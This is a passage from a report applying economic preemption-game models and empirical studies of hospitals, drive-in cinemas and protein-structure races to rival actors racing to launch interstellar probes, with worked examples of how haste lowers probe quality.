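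Two recent papers on AI development support the general point about lags. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology that may destroy both their businesses. Racing forever can be self-enforcing if each firm learns only slowly that the other has stopped, but not, under the same conditions, if each sees the other stop at once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can hide their progress for a fixed time. A longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms in both papers have a stronger reason for restraint than Red and Blue do, since either one's recklessness can ruin both, so the papers are better evidence that long lags are harmful than that short ones would be enough to stop a launch race.

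Suppose the first-mover share starts at 0.6, but after three and a half years Red and Blue can watch each other's launchers so closely that it falls to 0.5. In year 3, leading yields 0.47, following yields 0.40 and waiting for the joint launch yields 0.50. Red should therefore wait if it expects Blue to wait, but launch first if it expects Blue to launch. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither player could do better by changing its plan alone, and the model doesn't determine which will happen.

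### If both launch at once

At the preemption date, one player should launch and the other should hold back. Because the players are identical, the model gives no basis for choosing which one launches. If both launch after 2.2 years, each gets 0.33, less than the 0.40 it would have received by following.

Economists have found this hard to handle. Red's payoff from leading is still rising at the preemption date, so Red will launch then only if it expects Blue to launch as soon as Red hesitates. But in continuous time there is no next moment in which Blue could act. Blue could instead launch at a random time soon after the preemption date, and Steg gives the rate needed to stop Red from waiting. In the launch example, this rate is about one launch per day a day after that date and one per hour an hour after it, and it rises without limit closer to the date. Blue is therefore certain to have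 launched at the preemption date itself, which brings back the collision.

Fudenberg and Tirole's answer was to let the players go through an unlimited number of rounds in a single instant. In each round, each player launches with probability

α = (*L* − *F*)/(*L* − *M*),

and the rounds continue until somebody launches. Suppose that Red and Blue have somehow reached year 2.5 without a launch. Leading is worth 0.43, following 0.40 and a collision 0.36, so α is about 39%. The chance that both launch in the same round is then about 25%, and each player expects 0.40 overall. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), a paper on investment timing, calls this risk of simultaneous action the "cost of preemption", because it brings both players' expected payoffs down to the follower's. At the preemption date itself, the probability of a collision shrinks to zero and each player has an even chance of leading.

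*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) describes this equilibrium as natural when time comes in steps but hard to justify when it is continuous. Steg linked the two cases by letting the firms act only on the dates of a grid, such as once a month. He showed that every grid has exactly one equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy, and that as the steps get shorter, its outcome approaches the one that Fudenberg and Tirole described. In other equilibria, the firms take turns having the chance to go first, and the outcome can depend on the grid and on who starts. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler avoid the difficulty by assuming that if two firms try to invest at the same instant, a random draw lets only one succeed, and the other can then reconsider.

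Nobody would hold such a draw for rival launches. Real actors also need time to detect a launch and decide what to do, so time steps of hours or days describe them better than continuous time, and with such steps there is some chance that both launch bad probes together. The difficulty is less serious if a tiny lead is worth only a tiny amount. Fudenberg and Koh note that their model doesn't need the special 1985 strategies, because acting just before a rival gives almost the same payoff as acting together.

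### Evidence from hospitals and drive-in cinemas

Nobody can test the model on probes, but economists have looked for preemption in ordinary markets. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, Schmidt-Dengler (2006) studied when US hospitals bought magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. He estimated the profits and costs in a timing game from differences in adoption dates, local competition and demand across a panel of hospitals. He then simulated the hospitals' choices under other conditions to separate two effects of competition. One is business stealing, in which a rival's scanner takes patients and changes the value of a hospital's own. The other is preemption, in which a hospital changes its adoption date to buy before a rival. Competition changed adoption dates and payoffs substantially, mostly through business stealing. Preemption accounted for a significant but small part of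 the change.

In *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, a study of US drive-in cinemas, Gil, Houde and colleagues (2021) estimated that strategic motives raised the number of early entrants by as much as 50% in mid-size markets, without changing the long-run number of cinemas. Entering too early raised entry costs by 5% on average and lowered firms' expected value by 1%. In the published version, which uses data from 1945 to 1957, the estimated increase in early entry is up to 40%.

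These estimates assume that firms were playing the timing game and measure how strong preemption must have been. The cinema study also tests for preemption more directly. Preemption should be strongest in mid-size markets, where firms are least certain whether a rival will enter, and early entry followed the predicted pattern in those markets. Hoppe reports another study, by the economist David Genesove, of US newspapers in the 1960s. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy a new type of printing press. The absence of a rival may explain this, but so may a local market too weak to support two papers.

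Many cinemas opened early, but their owners lost very little by doing so. In the launch example, a 1% loss would correspond to a first-mover share of about 0.505. A cinema that opens first has to compete for customers every week once a second one opens, whereas whoever sends the first probe to reach a star might keep that star permanently.

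## Adjusting the result for unequal, numerous or secretive rivals

Red and Blue have so far been identical, and each has known exactly how good the other's probes were. Real rivals would probably reach the technology at different times, have different industrial capacities and hide what they could. There might also be more than two. Most of these changes delay the first launch, but a few bring it forward.

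### When one rival is ahead

If whoever launches first wins 90% of the prize, two equal rivals would launch after 0.24 years, with probes at 11% of full quality, and lose 80% of the prize. In an unequal version of this race, Blue starts its research three years after Red and learns at the same pace.

Blue has no working probes for the first three years. It then faces the same choice as before, and leading becomes worth as much to Blue as following at year 3.24. Red can work out this date, so it launches just before then, when its probes are at 80% of full quality, and gets a payoff of 0.72. Blue follows with nearly perfect probes and gets 0.10. The loss falls from 80% to about 18%.

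Rent equalization no longer holds. The threat from Blue still limits how long Red can wait, but it is weaker than the threat from an equal rival, so Red keeps some of the gain that an equal rival would have forced it to give up. The economist Michael Riordan showed in 1992 that when two firms compete to enter a market, the one that earns more from it enters first (described in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012, *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games*).

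If Blue is ℓ years behind, the first launch comes ℓ years later than it would between equals, and the share of the prize lost is

(2*s* − 1) × *e*<sup>−*kℓ*</sup>.

| Blue's delay | First launch, *s* = 0.9 | Prize lost | First launch, *s* = 0.6 | Prize lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 years | 80% | 2.2 years | 20% |
| 1 year | 1.24 years | 49% | 3.2 years | 12% |
| 3 years | 3.24 years | 18% | 5.2 years | 4% |
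| 5 years | 5.24 years | 7% | 7.2 years | 2% |
| 10 years | 10.24 years | 0.5% | 12.2 years | 0.1% |

With *k* = 0.5, the loss halves for every 1.4 years of lead. A clear leader is therefore much less dangerous to probe quality than a close race, but one actor then gets most of the universe.

Faster research helps less than a head start when the first-mover share is large. If Red and Blue start together but Blue learns half as fast, the loss for a share of 0.9 falls only from 80% to 71%, because the race ends within months, before Red's speed has made much difference. For a share of 0.6, the race lasts longer and the loss falls from 20% to 7%.

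A lead also disappears if Blue can steal the design, so a leader that doubts its own security will launch earlier. If Red expects Blue to obtain its plans at year 3, Red has to launch just before then. The loss is 20%, hardly worse than if Blue started from nothing at that date. If Red expects the theft after one year, the loss is 55%.

### When a small lead ends the race

In some races, a lead makes the other side give up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied two firms whose chance of making a discovery rises with experience. One firm alone would make a profit, but both would lose money if they kept going until one of them succeeded. In that case, even a tiny head start drives the second firm out immediately. The leader will be the first to have enough experience to break even with its rival still in the race, and from then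 on it will never quit. The follower knows it would have to drop out at that point, so it has no reason to spend anything before then.

This reasoning fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite, which might happen through a lucky breakthrough in an early stage of research or through secrecy. In one of the paper's examples, firms can advance one or two steps at a time, and each sees the other's progress only afterwards. A firm one step behind may catch up before the leader can react, so it sometimes keeps racing. A firm two steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. Firms that are level race hard. As the delay in seeing the other's progress approaches zero, any lead again becomes decisive.

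This result probably doesn't apply to probes, because it depends on the race being too expensive for two, which is doubtful when the prize is billions of galaxies and research costs are tiny beside it. Second place is also worth something in a launch race, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing. Blue would probably keep going even if Red were visibly and safely ahead. Red's lead would then postpone the launch by a few years without ending the threat, so Red could not wait for its no-rival launch date.

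### When one rival is richer

An actor can also be stronger because it has more energy and material. Sandberg considers two groups with mature technology that start from the same place at the same time. The richer group reaches every target first, because it can send probes of the same mass as the poorer group's and use its extra resources to make them faster. In the earlier example of a 200-light-year race, its probes could leave up to 120 years after the poorer group's and still arrive first.

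The poorer group's best reply is to concentrate on a few targets. If it has 20% of the resources and the richer group spreads its 80% evenly, the poorer group can commit more resources than its rival to any set of fewer than a quarter of the targets. The richer group can prevent this only if it knows which targets to defend. Sandberg's result therefore requires both sides to see each other's plans, and he expects hidden information and randomized choices to matter a great deal.

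Sandberg's suggestion that rational rivals might wait for mature technology also may not hold when one side is richer. The richer group should launch early only if it thinks further gains in speed will be smaller than its advantage in resources. If both sides wait, the richer one wins. The poorer group can foresee this, so it has little reason to cooperate, and Sandberg notes that it may prefer to launch early and secretly.

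The same concern arises in a version of the launch example where Red and Blue have equally good probes but Red has more industry, so Red would win 90% of the prize by going first and Blue only 60%. Blue gets 10% if it follows, so it prefers to lead from about year 0.4. Red gets 40% if it follows, so it prefers to follow until about year 1.2. Blue therefore launches first, just before year 1.2, with probes at 44% of full quality. Blue gets 27% of the prize, Red gets 40%, and a third is lost. The stronger side went first when its advantage was a head start in research, but when its advantage is industry that also makes it a good follower, the weaker side may go first because it would get less by following.

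The poorer group could instead settle nearby systems first and use their resources to overtake its rival, as in the earlier example. This works better over longer distances, where a few years spent gathering resources matter less. Sandberg adds that the richer group loses only through a serious mistake, since it could have sent faster probes to the same nearby systems and taken them first. The plan also depends on putting the new resources to use quickly. In the example, the poorer group wins by only 26 years, but Armstrong and Sandberg had estimated that putting a new system's resources to use would take about 40 years. A delay that long would make the plan fail at 200 light-years, though it could still succeed over thousands.

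All of these advantages from wealth disappear once dust or radiation, and not energy, limits the probes' speed.

### Whether the Sun decides the race first

The contest might be over before anyone launches a probe towards another star. One actor could gain lasting control of the future while still on Earth, through advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody did, one could gain it within the solar system by building collectors around the Sun, which supplies nearly all of the system's energy. The race for other stars would determine who controls the future only if both of these earlier contests ended without a winner.

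The argument for the second stage depends on exponential growth, because collectors can power the mining and manufacturing that produce more collectors. If their number doubles every year, an actor has about a thousandth of its final total ten years before it finishes, and a rival that starts a year later always has half as many as the leader until the leader runs out of room. If the number doubles every month, a one-year lead gives the leader about 4,000 times as many collectors as its rival. The leader could then place its collectors closer to the Sun to shade its rivals' collectors, or use its energy to stop its rivals from launching.

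An actor that ignored the Sun and headed straight for Alpha Centauri would have much less energy for its launch than a rival that took the Sun first, so its probe would travel more slowly. If the probe relied on a laser at home to push it or slow it down, the rival could interrupt the beam. The rival could launch later and still claim more stars.

One objection is that a full year's lead may be unlikely, because any actor with self-copying machines would have the same reason to start growing at once. The same kind of growth on Earth might also give one actor a decisive advantage before anyone built much in space, in which case building around the Sun would only confirm that advantage. A secret start also seems hard, because today's space industry is so far from this capability that closing the gap quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme. An owner that had to send power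 and data across planetary distances, while radiation constantly damaged its equipment, might not keep control for long.

The objection about the length of the lead weakens the prediction that one actor will win, but not the claim that the Sun matters more than the first interstellar launch. That claim is convincing for a race to remote galaxies, which needs enormous numbers of probes. It is weaker for the nearest stars, because a single small probe needs so little energy that an actor losing the contest for the Sun would still have enough to send a few.

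If one actor wins control of the Sun, it has no rival left and can wait until the launch date it would have chosen without rivals. The harm from racing then comes earlier, when the collectors are built, and the owner can replace bad collectors more easily than it could replace a departed probe at its target. But an actor that sees it is losing must launch before the winner can stop it. It can no longer count on having time to wait for a better probe, and this brings the first launch forward.

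### Three or more rivals

Suppose the first of three equal actors to launch wins 60% of the prize, the second 30% and the last 10%. The last can wait until its probes are nearly perfect, so it gets 10% of the prize. The other two places can't be worth more than that, or another actor would launch earlier to take them. The second launch therefore happens when probes reach a third of full quality, after 0.8 years, and the first when they reach a sixth, after 0.4 years. All three actors get 10%, and the remaining 70% of the prize is lost.

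With two actors and the same first-mover share of 0.6, the launch came after 2.2 years and the loss was 20%. The third actor makes the race much worse by reducing the last actor's share. For *n* equal actors, the loss is 1 minus *n* times that share, so four actors who expected the last of them to get nothing would lose 100%.

This calculation assumes that the three end up with equal payoffs. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the threat of preemption ensures this for two firms, but not for larger numbers in general. Their firms earn money before they buy the new technology, and lose some of it each time a rival buys. What the remaining firms can expect then depends on when the earlier purchases took place, and the rest of the race can end in more than one way, so the threat of preemption need not equalize payoffs. Identical actors who earn nothing from the stars until they launch avoid this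 complication and still end up with equal payoffs.

More rivals can also make several actors move at the same moment. In the earlier example of two firms buying a technology that keeps getting cheaper, the first purchase came after 10.1 years. Suppose there is a third firm, and each firm with the technology earns 440 a year while it is alone, 300 once two have it and 150 once all three do. The last firm then buys after 15.9 years. Being second is so much more profitable than being third that competition brings the second purchase forward to 11 years. A firm that bought earlier would be alone only until then, and the extra profit would not make up for the higher price. Two firms therefore buy together after 11 years, almost a year later than the first purchase when there were only two firms.

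Launches would cluster in this way only if a longer lead won more territory. In the example with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, a lead of a day wins as much as a lead of a year, so rivals always have a reason to launch slightly earlier and the launches stay apart. Clustering is more plausible with heavy probes that take centuries to launch, because the leader then claims more territory with each extra year before anyone else starts.

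The strongest of three unequal rivals may not go first, even if it has the kind of advantage that would make it go first in a race of two. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler construct a case with one efficient firm and two weaker ones. If the efficient firm enters first, the two weaker firms race each other for second place, so its monopoly is short. If a weaker firm enters first, the efficient firm has less reason to hurry, because its only remaining rival is weak. The weaker firm then has the market to itself for longer, which can outweigh its lower profits. In that case it enters first, the efficient firm second and the other weak firm last. They prove only that this order is possible and don't show that it is common, but their result is a reason not to assume that the most capable of several space powers will launch first.

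### Doubts about whether the rival can launch

Blue might not be sure that Red can go first. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, divides firms into innovators, which can adopt a technology at any time, and imitators, which can adopt it only after another firm has. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's.

Even a small suspicion that a rival is an imitator, which never launches first, upsets the reasoning behind the preemption date. Suppose Blue expects Red to launch on a certain day if it can. If the day passes without a launch, Blue concludes that Red is an imitator and stops hurrying. Red therefore has a reason to let the day pass even if it is able to launch. In equilibrium, both innovators hold back for a while and then launch at random times. The longer neither launches, the more each believes that the other can't go first.

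Hendricks's equations have a simple solution in the launch example because the follower always gets 1 − *s*. If each side thinks there is a probability *p* that the other is an imitator, nobody launches until leading is worth

(1 − *s*) + *p*(2*s* − 1).

The table gives the results for a first-mover share of 0.9 when both sides are in fact able to launch.

| Probability each gives to the other being an imitator | Earliest launch | Average share of the prize lost |
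|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 years | 80% |
| 1% | 0.26 years | 78% |
| 10% | 0.45 years | 67% |
| 30% | 0.95 years | 47% |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 31% |

Doubt delays the launch, but only slightly if the doubt is small. Hendricks finds that the delay can be longer, because in his model the follower also gains as the technology gets cheaper. In his straight-line approximation, if the follower's payoff rises 90% as fast as the leader's, a 1% doubt makes firms hold back for 63% of the period in which they are tempted to preempt. If the follower's payoff doesn't rise at all, as in the launch example, the same doubt makes them hold back for only 1% of that period.

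Experiments suggest that people wait longer than the basic theory predicts. Hendricks reports a study by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey of the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. In theory the first player should end it immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted a model in which players believed there was a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would never end the game first. The players were people in a laboratory playing for modest sums, so the study is better evidence that the prediction is fragile than of how governments or AI systems would behave.

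An actor may not even know whether it has a rival. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010), each player becomes able to move at a random, secret time. A player learns that it has a rival only when the rival moves, and by then the game is over because the first mover takes everything. In the launch version of this game, if both players knew from the start that the other was ready, both would launch as soon as anything worked, and the whole prize would be lost.

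Now suppose that each actor has a 10% chance a year of becoming able to launch, and that a newcomer starts with the best design then available. An actor that is ready early launches between year 1.7 and year 3.6, with probes at 58% to 83% of full quality. Until year 3.6, quality improves by more than 10% a year, so waiting is worth the 10% yearly risk that a rival will appear. After that, waiting is no longer worth the risk, and any actor that becomes able to launch does so at once. An actor that is ready from the start can expect 0.58 of the prize. It would expect the same if it had no rival but faced a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe.

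Bobtcheff and Mariotti point out that their model connects two older ones. If rivals appear very rarely, each player acts much like Reinganum's first firm, which can choose its best date. If they appear very quickly, the result approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's, in which preemption uses up the gains from waiting. Between these extremes, a player benefits if its rival thinks the player isn't ready, but the rival finds this harder to believe as the years pass.

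### Secret progress and secret launches

Even if each side knows that the other exists, it may not know how good the other's designs are. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose inventions improve through random breakthroughs, which each firm keeps secret until it files for a patent. Each firm files once its invention is good enough, and it lowers that standard over time. At first the rival has probably achieved little, so waiting carries little risk. Later the rival may be one breakthrough away from filing, so each firm becomes willing to file with a weaker invention.

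Hopenhayn and Squintani find that firms wait longer on average when their progress is secret than when it is all public. When each firm can see the other's position, fear of preemption makes one willing to file a weaker invention, which increases the other's fear and makes it willing to do the same. Secrecy interrupts this because neither firm knows how close the other is. The comparison is conservative because the public version of the game has several equilibria, and Hopenhayn and Squintani use the one in which firms wait longest. Even with secrecy, if each firm's invention affects only its own payoff, both file earlier than they would as a team.

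If this result applies to probes, secret research would delay launches. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes restraint harder is compatible with this because it concerns a different situation. In their model, firms hold back because each can respond if the other doesn't, and secrecy weakens that threat. Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms aren't trying to sustain restraint, so secrecy removes information that would have frightened them into moving sooner. Secret research could therefore slow a race between rivals who have no agreement to wait, but undermine such an agreement where one exists.

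If rivals can see each other's launches, they can respond quickly, which can reduce the first-mover advantage. Seeing each other's research has a different effect, because rivals who hear of a breakthrough learn that they have little time left to launch first.

Sandberg gives the weaker side, Blue, little chance without surprise, so it has the most to gain from hiding a launch. Blue could surprise Red by launching earlier than Red thinks it can, or by hiding which few targets it has chosen until Red's faster probes can no longer overtake its own.

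A stronger actor that fears such a surprise may launch earlier, but only if its suspicion is fairly strong. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that the first-mover share is 0.9 and Blue appears to be three years behind, but Red suspects that Blue is secretly only one year behind and would launch as soon as going first was worthwhile. Red can launch just before year 1.24 and get a certain 0.41. If it waits until year 3.24, it gets 0.72 if Blue really is three years behind and 0.10 if Blue has already launched. Waiting is better unless Red thinks the chance of a hidden programme is more than 49%. With a smaller lead, Red would gain less by waiting, so a weaker suspicion would justify launching early.

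### Doubts about the prize

Nobody knows how much distant stars will be worth to those who claim them, or whether a probe whose design passed every test at home will work when it arrives. The chance to learn such things before making an irreversible decision has what economists call option value. In 2002, Helen Weeds applied this idea to competing research projects, using a model where the value of the innovation changes randomly over time. Greater uncertainty gives each competitor more reason to wait.

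Whether doubt about the prize's value would delay a probe launch depends on the cost of launching. Suppose there is an even chance that the prize is worthless. If launching is almost free, an actor loses almost nothing by claiming a worthless star, so the doubt halves the value of both leading and following and the preemption date doesn't change.

Now suppose that launching does a side harm equal to a quarter of the full prize, perhaps because it is likely to start a war, and that both sides will learn the prize's value in year 5. With a first-mover share of 0.6, launching first before year 5 is worth at most 0.05 of the full prize on average, while letting the other side go first and following only if the news is good is worth 0.075. Neither side therefore launches before year 5. If the news is good, both then launch immediately with probes at 92% of full quality, and about 8% of the prize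 is lost, compared with 20% if both had known its value from the start. With a first-mover share of 0.9, the delay is much shorter, because following would do a side more harm than good and launching first is worthwhile from year 1.6, even though the prize may be worthless.

Hendricks similarly found that a small chance of the technology failing hardly changes the race when preemption gains are large. But when the gains are small and the first adopter would lose money on a bad technology, each firm prefers to let the other try it first. Both then adopt too late, whereas the usual problem is adopting too early.

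In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two firms repeatedly add capacity in a market that grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both to invest together on the date best for society. Even when the timing is not ideal, they keep their profits under a wide range of realistic conditions. Models with a single investment may therefore exaggerate the damage from preemption. Settling the universe would also take many investments, as each wave of probes builds the next. But the result probably applies less well to launches, because an actor that loses a star may never get another chance at it, whereas a firm that comes second can still compete for later customers.

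Rivals could also pay to investigate instead of waiting for news. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* models two players who can secretly buy information before choosing between a safe action and a risky one that rewards whoever takes it first. More investigation by one player can lead the other to investigate either more or less, depending on their initial beliefs, so a programme that investigates carefully would not necessarily lead its rival to do the same.

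A follower would learn slowly from the leader's launch. A failure at the launcher might be visible immediately, but a probe sent to Alpha Centauri at 99% of the speed of light would take more than four years to arrive, and its first signal would take another four to return. A follower that waited for the result would give the leader almost nine years to claim other nearby stars. For a galaxy millions of light-years away, the follower would have to decide without knowing whether the leader's probe had worked.

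## Estimating how much haste lowers probe quality

So far, this report has treated probe quality as a single number that rises smoothly with time. A real design could be excellent in one respect and useless in another, and its owner could fix some faults after launch but not others. A race does less damage if most of the faults it causes can be fixed after launch.

### The four parts of quality

A probe secures the full value of its target only if it travels fast enough, survives the trip, builds an industry on arrival and then uses that industry for something worthwhile. Failing at any one of these wastes the other three, so it makes sense to score each one and multiply the scores. If a hurried design reaches 70% of its potential on each of the four, the whole probe reaches only 24%.

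Over intergalactic distances, a slow probe can make up some of its lost range by stopping to relaunch. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, which limits how far it gets. According to calculations that Sandberg reports, a probe that leaves at half the speed of light and never relaunches can reach galaxies about 4 billion light-years away. If it stops every billion years and uses local material to launch again, it can reach about 7.5 billion light-years, which gives it access to more than six times the volume. Relaunching works only if the probe can build a launcher, and it doesn't help against a rival whose probe arrives first.

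Nobody can repair a probe that has hit a large dust grain. Its owner can send another, but only while the target is still free. Small weaknesses matter much more on long trips than on short ones. In one of Sandberg's models, faster probes are more vulnerable and the chance of survival falls exponentially with distance, so a probe with a 90% chance of surviving ten light-years would have a 35% chance of surviving 100 and about a 0.003% chance of surviving 1,000. Test flights near home would not reveal every weakness. Sandberg estimates that the largest grain a probe meets while crossing the Milky Way would be at least 7,000 times as wide as the typical grain it meets over the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

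A probe's ability to build depends partly on software, which a radio message could correct, and partly on hardware, which the probe could improve only if enough of it already worked to make better parts. Errors may also accumulate as each generation copies itself. A probe's goals consist entirely of information, so a message could in principle replace all of them.

### Models in which waiting improves the product

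Competition doesn't always make people hurry. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, modelled two firms that start from the same new technology and can each bring out one product. The longer a firm spends on development, the better its product. The first firm to enter the market has it to itself until the other arrives. After that, each firm's profit depends on how much better or worse its product is than its rival's.

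The follower waits for a fixed time after the leader enters, long enough to make its product clearly better but not so long that the delay outweighs the gain. The leader's behaviour depends on whether its preferred entry date comes before or after the date on which leading becomes as profitable as following. If the preferred date comes after, each firm tries to enter just ahead of the other, and they end up with equal payoffs, as in the usual race. If it comes before, one firm enters on that date with a modest product and the other enters later with a better one. Neither firm hurries and no rent is lost in this second case, which Dutta and colleagues call a maturation equilibrium.

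The later firm earns more, but the leader cannot make its rival go first. In the paper's worked example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they will pay for quality, because two very different products then compete less on price.

In the launch example, the leader can never get more than *s* and the follower gets 1 − *s*, so a maturation equilibrium requires a first-mover share of no more than one half. The share can be that low for remote galaxies while designs are still getting faster, because a later probe can overtake an earlier one. Each side might even wait for the other, since it would lose almost nothing by the delay, but both have an incentive to hurry when the targets are nearby stars.

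Dutta and colleagues add that their model can allow for products that keep improving after they reach the market, provided they improve faster in the laboratory. For probes, this condition would require designs at home to improve faster than radio messages can improve the probes already in flight.

The firms in that model can see whether a rival has entered and how good the available technology is, but scientists often don't know whether anyone else is working on their idea. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models two researchers who each have a breakthrough at a random, secret time. Each decides how long to let the idea mature before publishing, and whoever publishes first gets all the credit. If both knew they had made the breakthrough at the same moment, neither would let it mature at all. Because neither knows whether the other has made it yet, both wait for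 a while and keep some of the value of waiting.

If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, the best time to wait, *m*, satisfies

*L*′(*m*)/*L*(*m*) = λ,

where *L*(*m*) is what the idea is worth to a researcher who publishes it first after developing it for a time *m*. The left side is the percentage rate at which the idea is still gaining value. A researcher should keep working while this is higher than the rate at which a rival might publish, and stop when the two are equal.

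With the quality curve from the launch example, 1 − *e*<sup>−*km*</sup>, the rule implies that each actor launches when its probes reach a quality of *k*/(*k* + λ).

| Average time for a rival to make its breakthrough | Time spent on the design, *k* = 0.5 | Quality at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 7.9 years | 98% |
| 10 years | 3.6 years | 83% |
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 50% |
| 1 year | 10 months | 33% |

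Quality depends only on the ratio of development speed to the rate at which rivals appear. If AI made both ten times faster, actors would launch equally good probes in a tenth of the time. If only the rate at which rivals appear increased, quality would fall. In their more general model, Bobtcheff and colleagues likewise find that ideas mature for less time as breakthroughs become more frequent, but that better development methods can offset this.

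They also find that when two researchers differ in ability, the more able one always lets ideas mature longer. A wider gap in how often they have breakthroughs tends to lower the overall quality of research because it increases the risk of preemption, while a wider gap in how well they can develop their ideas tends to raise quality.

### Evidence from protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether scientists do worse work when they fear losing a race. They used the Protein Data Bank, an archive where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most of them work out a shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein and building a model that fits the resulting pattern. The archive records when a team collected its data and when it submitted its model. Software scores how precise the data are and how well the model fits them,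 and few other fields have such objective measures of quality.

Hill and Stein selected 20,434 of the roughly 129,000 X-ray structures deposited up to 2018, keeping those in which a team had solved a protein for the first time. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting, from facts available before the work began, how often other scientists would cite the result. Teams working on proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be racing another team than those working on proteins at the 10th. They also spent about two and a half months less on work that typically lasted 1.8 years, and produced structures about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

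Adjusting for the size and complexity of the protein, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Most of the gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist. They then looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Ordinary laboratories matched the quality of these groups' work on low-potential proteins but fell behind on high-potential ones. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, a figure they consider conservative.

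In a separate survey experiment, researchers in several fields answered questions about hypothetical projects that were randomly assigned different levels of competition. Those who thought the competition was strong chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

The differences are large enough to matter to people who use the structures. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures miss a proposed precision threshold for drug design, and about 45% miss a threshold for how well the model fits the data.

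The reward for winning is modest. In a companion study of races in the same archive, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that losing teams received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. A 2023 version of the study reports that they were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. If citations were the whole prize, the winner's share would be about 0.56, and the formula for the launch race would predict a loss of about 12%. The true share may be higher, since a paper in a top journal can establish a scientist's career. Even so, scientists apparently sacrifice quality in races where second place still earns much of the reward.

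Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, which is encouraging for the prospect of repairing a bad probe. But they usually needed an entirely new experiment to improve a structure, which typically cost $120,000, more than it would have cost the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

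This is good evidence that competition makes skilled people hurry, but it gives no direct estimate of *q*, because a standard deviation of crystal quality has no equivalent in probe design. It may also understate how hard the damage would be to undo. Anyone can later study a protein more carefully, whereas a star may belong permanently to whoever sent the bad probe. The races were also between human scientists. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of AI-predicted protein structures only in July 2021. AI systems designing probes might respond to competition differently.

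### Probes as gambles

An actor that is losing a launch race might knowingly send a probe that will probably fail, whereas scientists in a hurry still submit work that they expect to be useful. Once both sides have reached top speed, the weaker side can no longer win by concentrating its resources on a few faster probes. Sandberg thinks the stronger side could then use its extra resources to settle the safe targets, forcing the weaker side to rely on risky probes or risky targets. He compares these probes to lottery tickets and assumes that the weaker side's chance of winning equals the ratio of its resources to its rival's, so a group with a quarter of its rival's resources would win about one time in four.

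Such a gamble can be rational. A probe with a 90% chance of surviving is worth nothing to its owner if it always arrives second, so the owner would do better with a lighter, faster probe that has only a 10% chance of surviving but arrives first if it does.

A weaker actor that gambles on a hasty launch bears most of the loss itself, because a probe that breaks up on the way leaves its target free for the stronger side. The gamble is worse for everyone if the actor saves weight by leaving out the computer that checks each copy for errors, because its probe may then arrive first, take the star and build something nobody wants.

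### Launching before deciding what the probes are for

Haste may damage a probe's goals more than any other part of its quality. Advanced AI might fairly quickly solve the engineering problem of building a probe that travels almost as fast as physics allows, but deciding what to do with billions of galaxies is a philosophical problem that may well take longer. A racing actor has to launch once its probes are as fast as anyone's can be, because further delay would mean losing. It would also use most of its computing power to win the race, leaving little for reflection. Its probes would carry goals that it might reject after more thought.

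This argument depends on a guess about which problem takes longer to solve. Even if the guess is right, nobody knows how bad goals chosen in haste would be. They might be close enough to right that the future would turn out almost as well as it could have. An actor with a lead could also delay somewhat and still launch first. One that launched late would still get part of the universe, though perhaps a small part, because the earlier probes would already have been multiplying. If AI systems ran both sides' programmes, they might be able to coordinate and avoid the race.

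On the other hand, perhaps only a very narrow range of outcomes is any good. A single probe with well-considered goals might then be worth more than a trillion with hasty ones, and an actor that believed this should take its time even if it lost almost everything as a result. In the launch example with a first-mover share of 0.9, an actor prefers to come second if its early probes are worth less than 11% as much as perfect ones. With a share of 0.99, that threshold falls to 1%.

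An actor that waits in order to reflect leaves most of the territory to a less thoughtful rival. One commenter on *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, suggested that a race to launch probes could put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage.

Suppose Red and Blue are equally good engineers and the first-mover share is 0.9. Red is satisfied with its goals and cares only about the hardware, so the value of its probes rises at the usual rate, *k* = 0.5. Blue wants to think carefully about its goals, so by its own standards its probes improve at a tenth of that rate. Blue would rather follow than lead until about year 2.4. Red can therefore wait until just before then, when its probes are at 69% of full quality by Red's standards. Red gets a payoff of 0.62 and Blue gets 0.10, losing most of the territory only because its probes take longer to meet its own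 standards.

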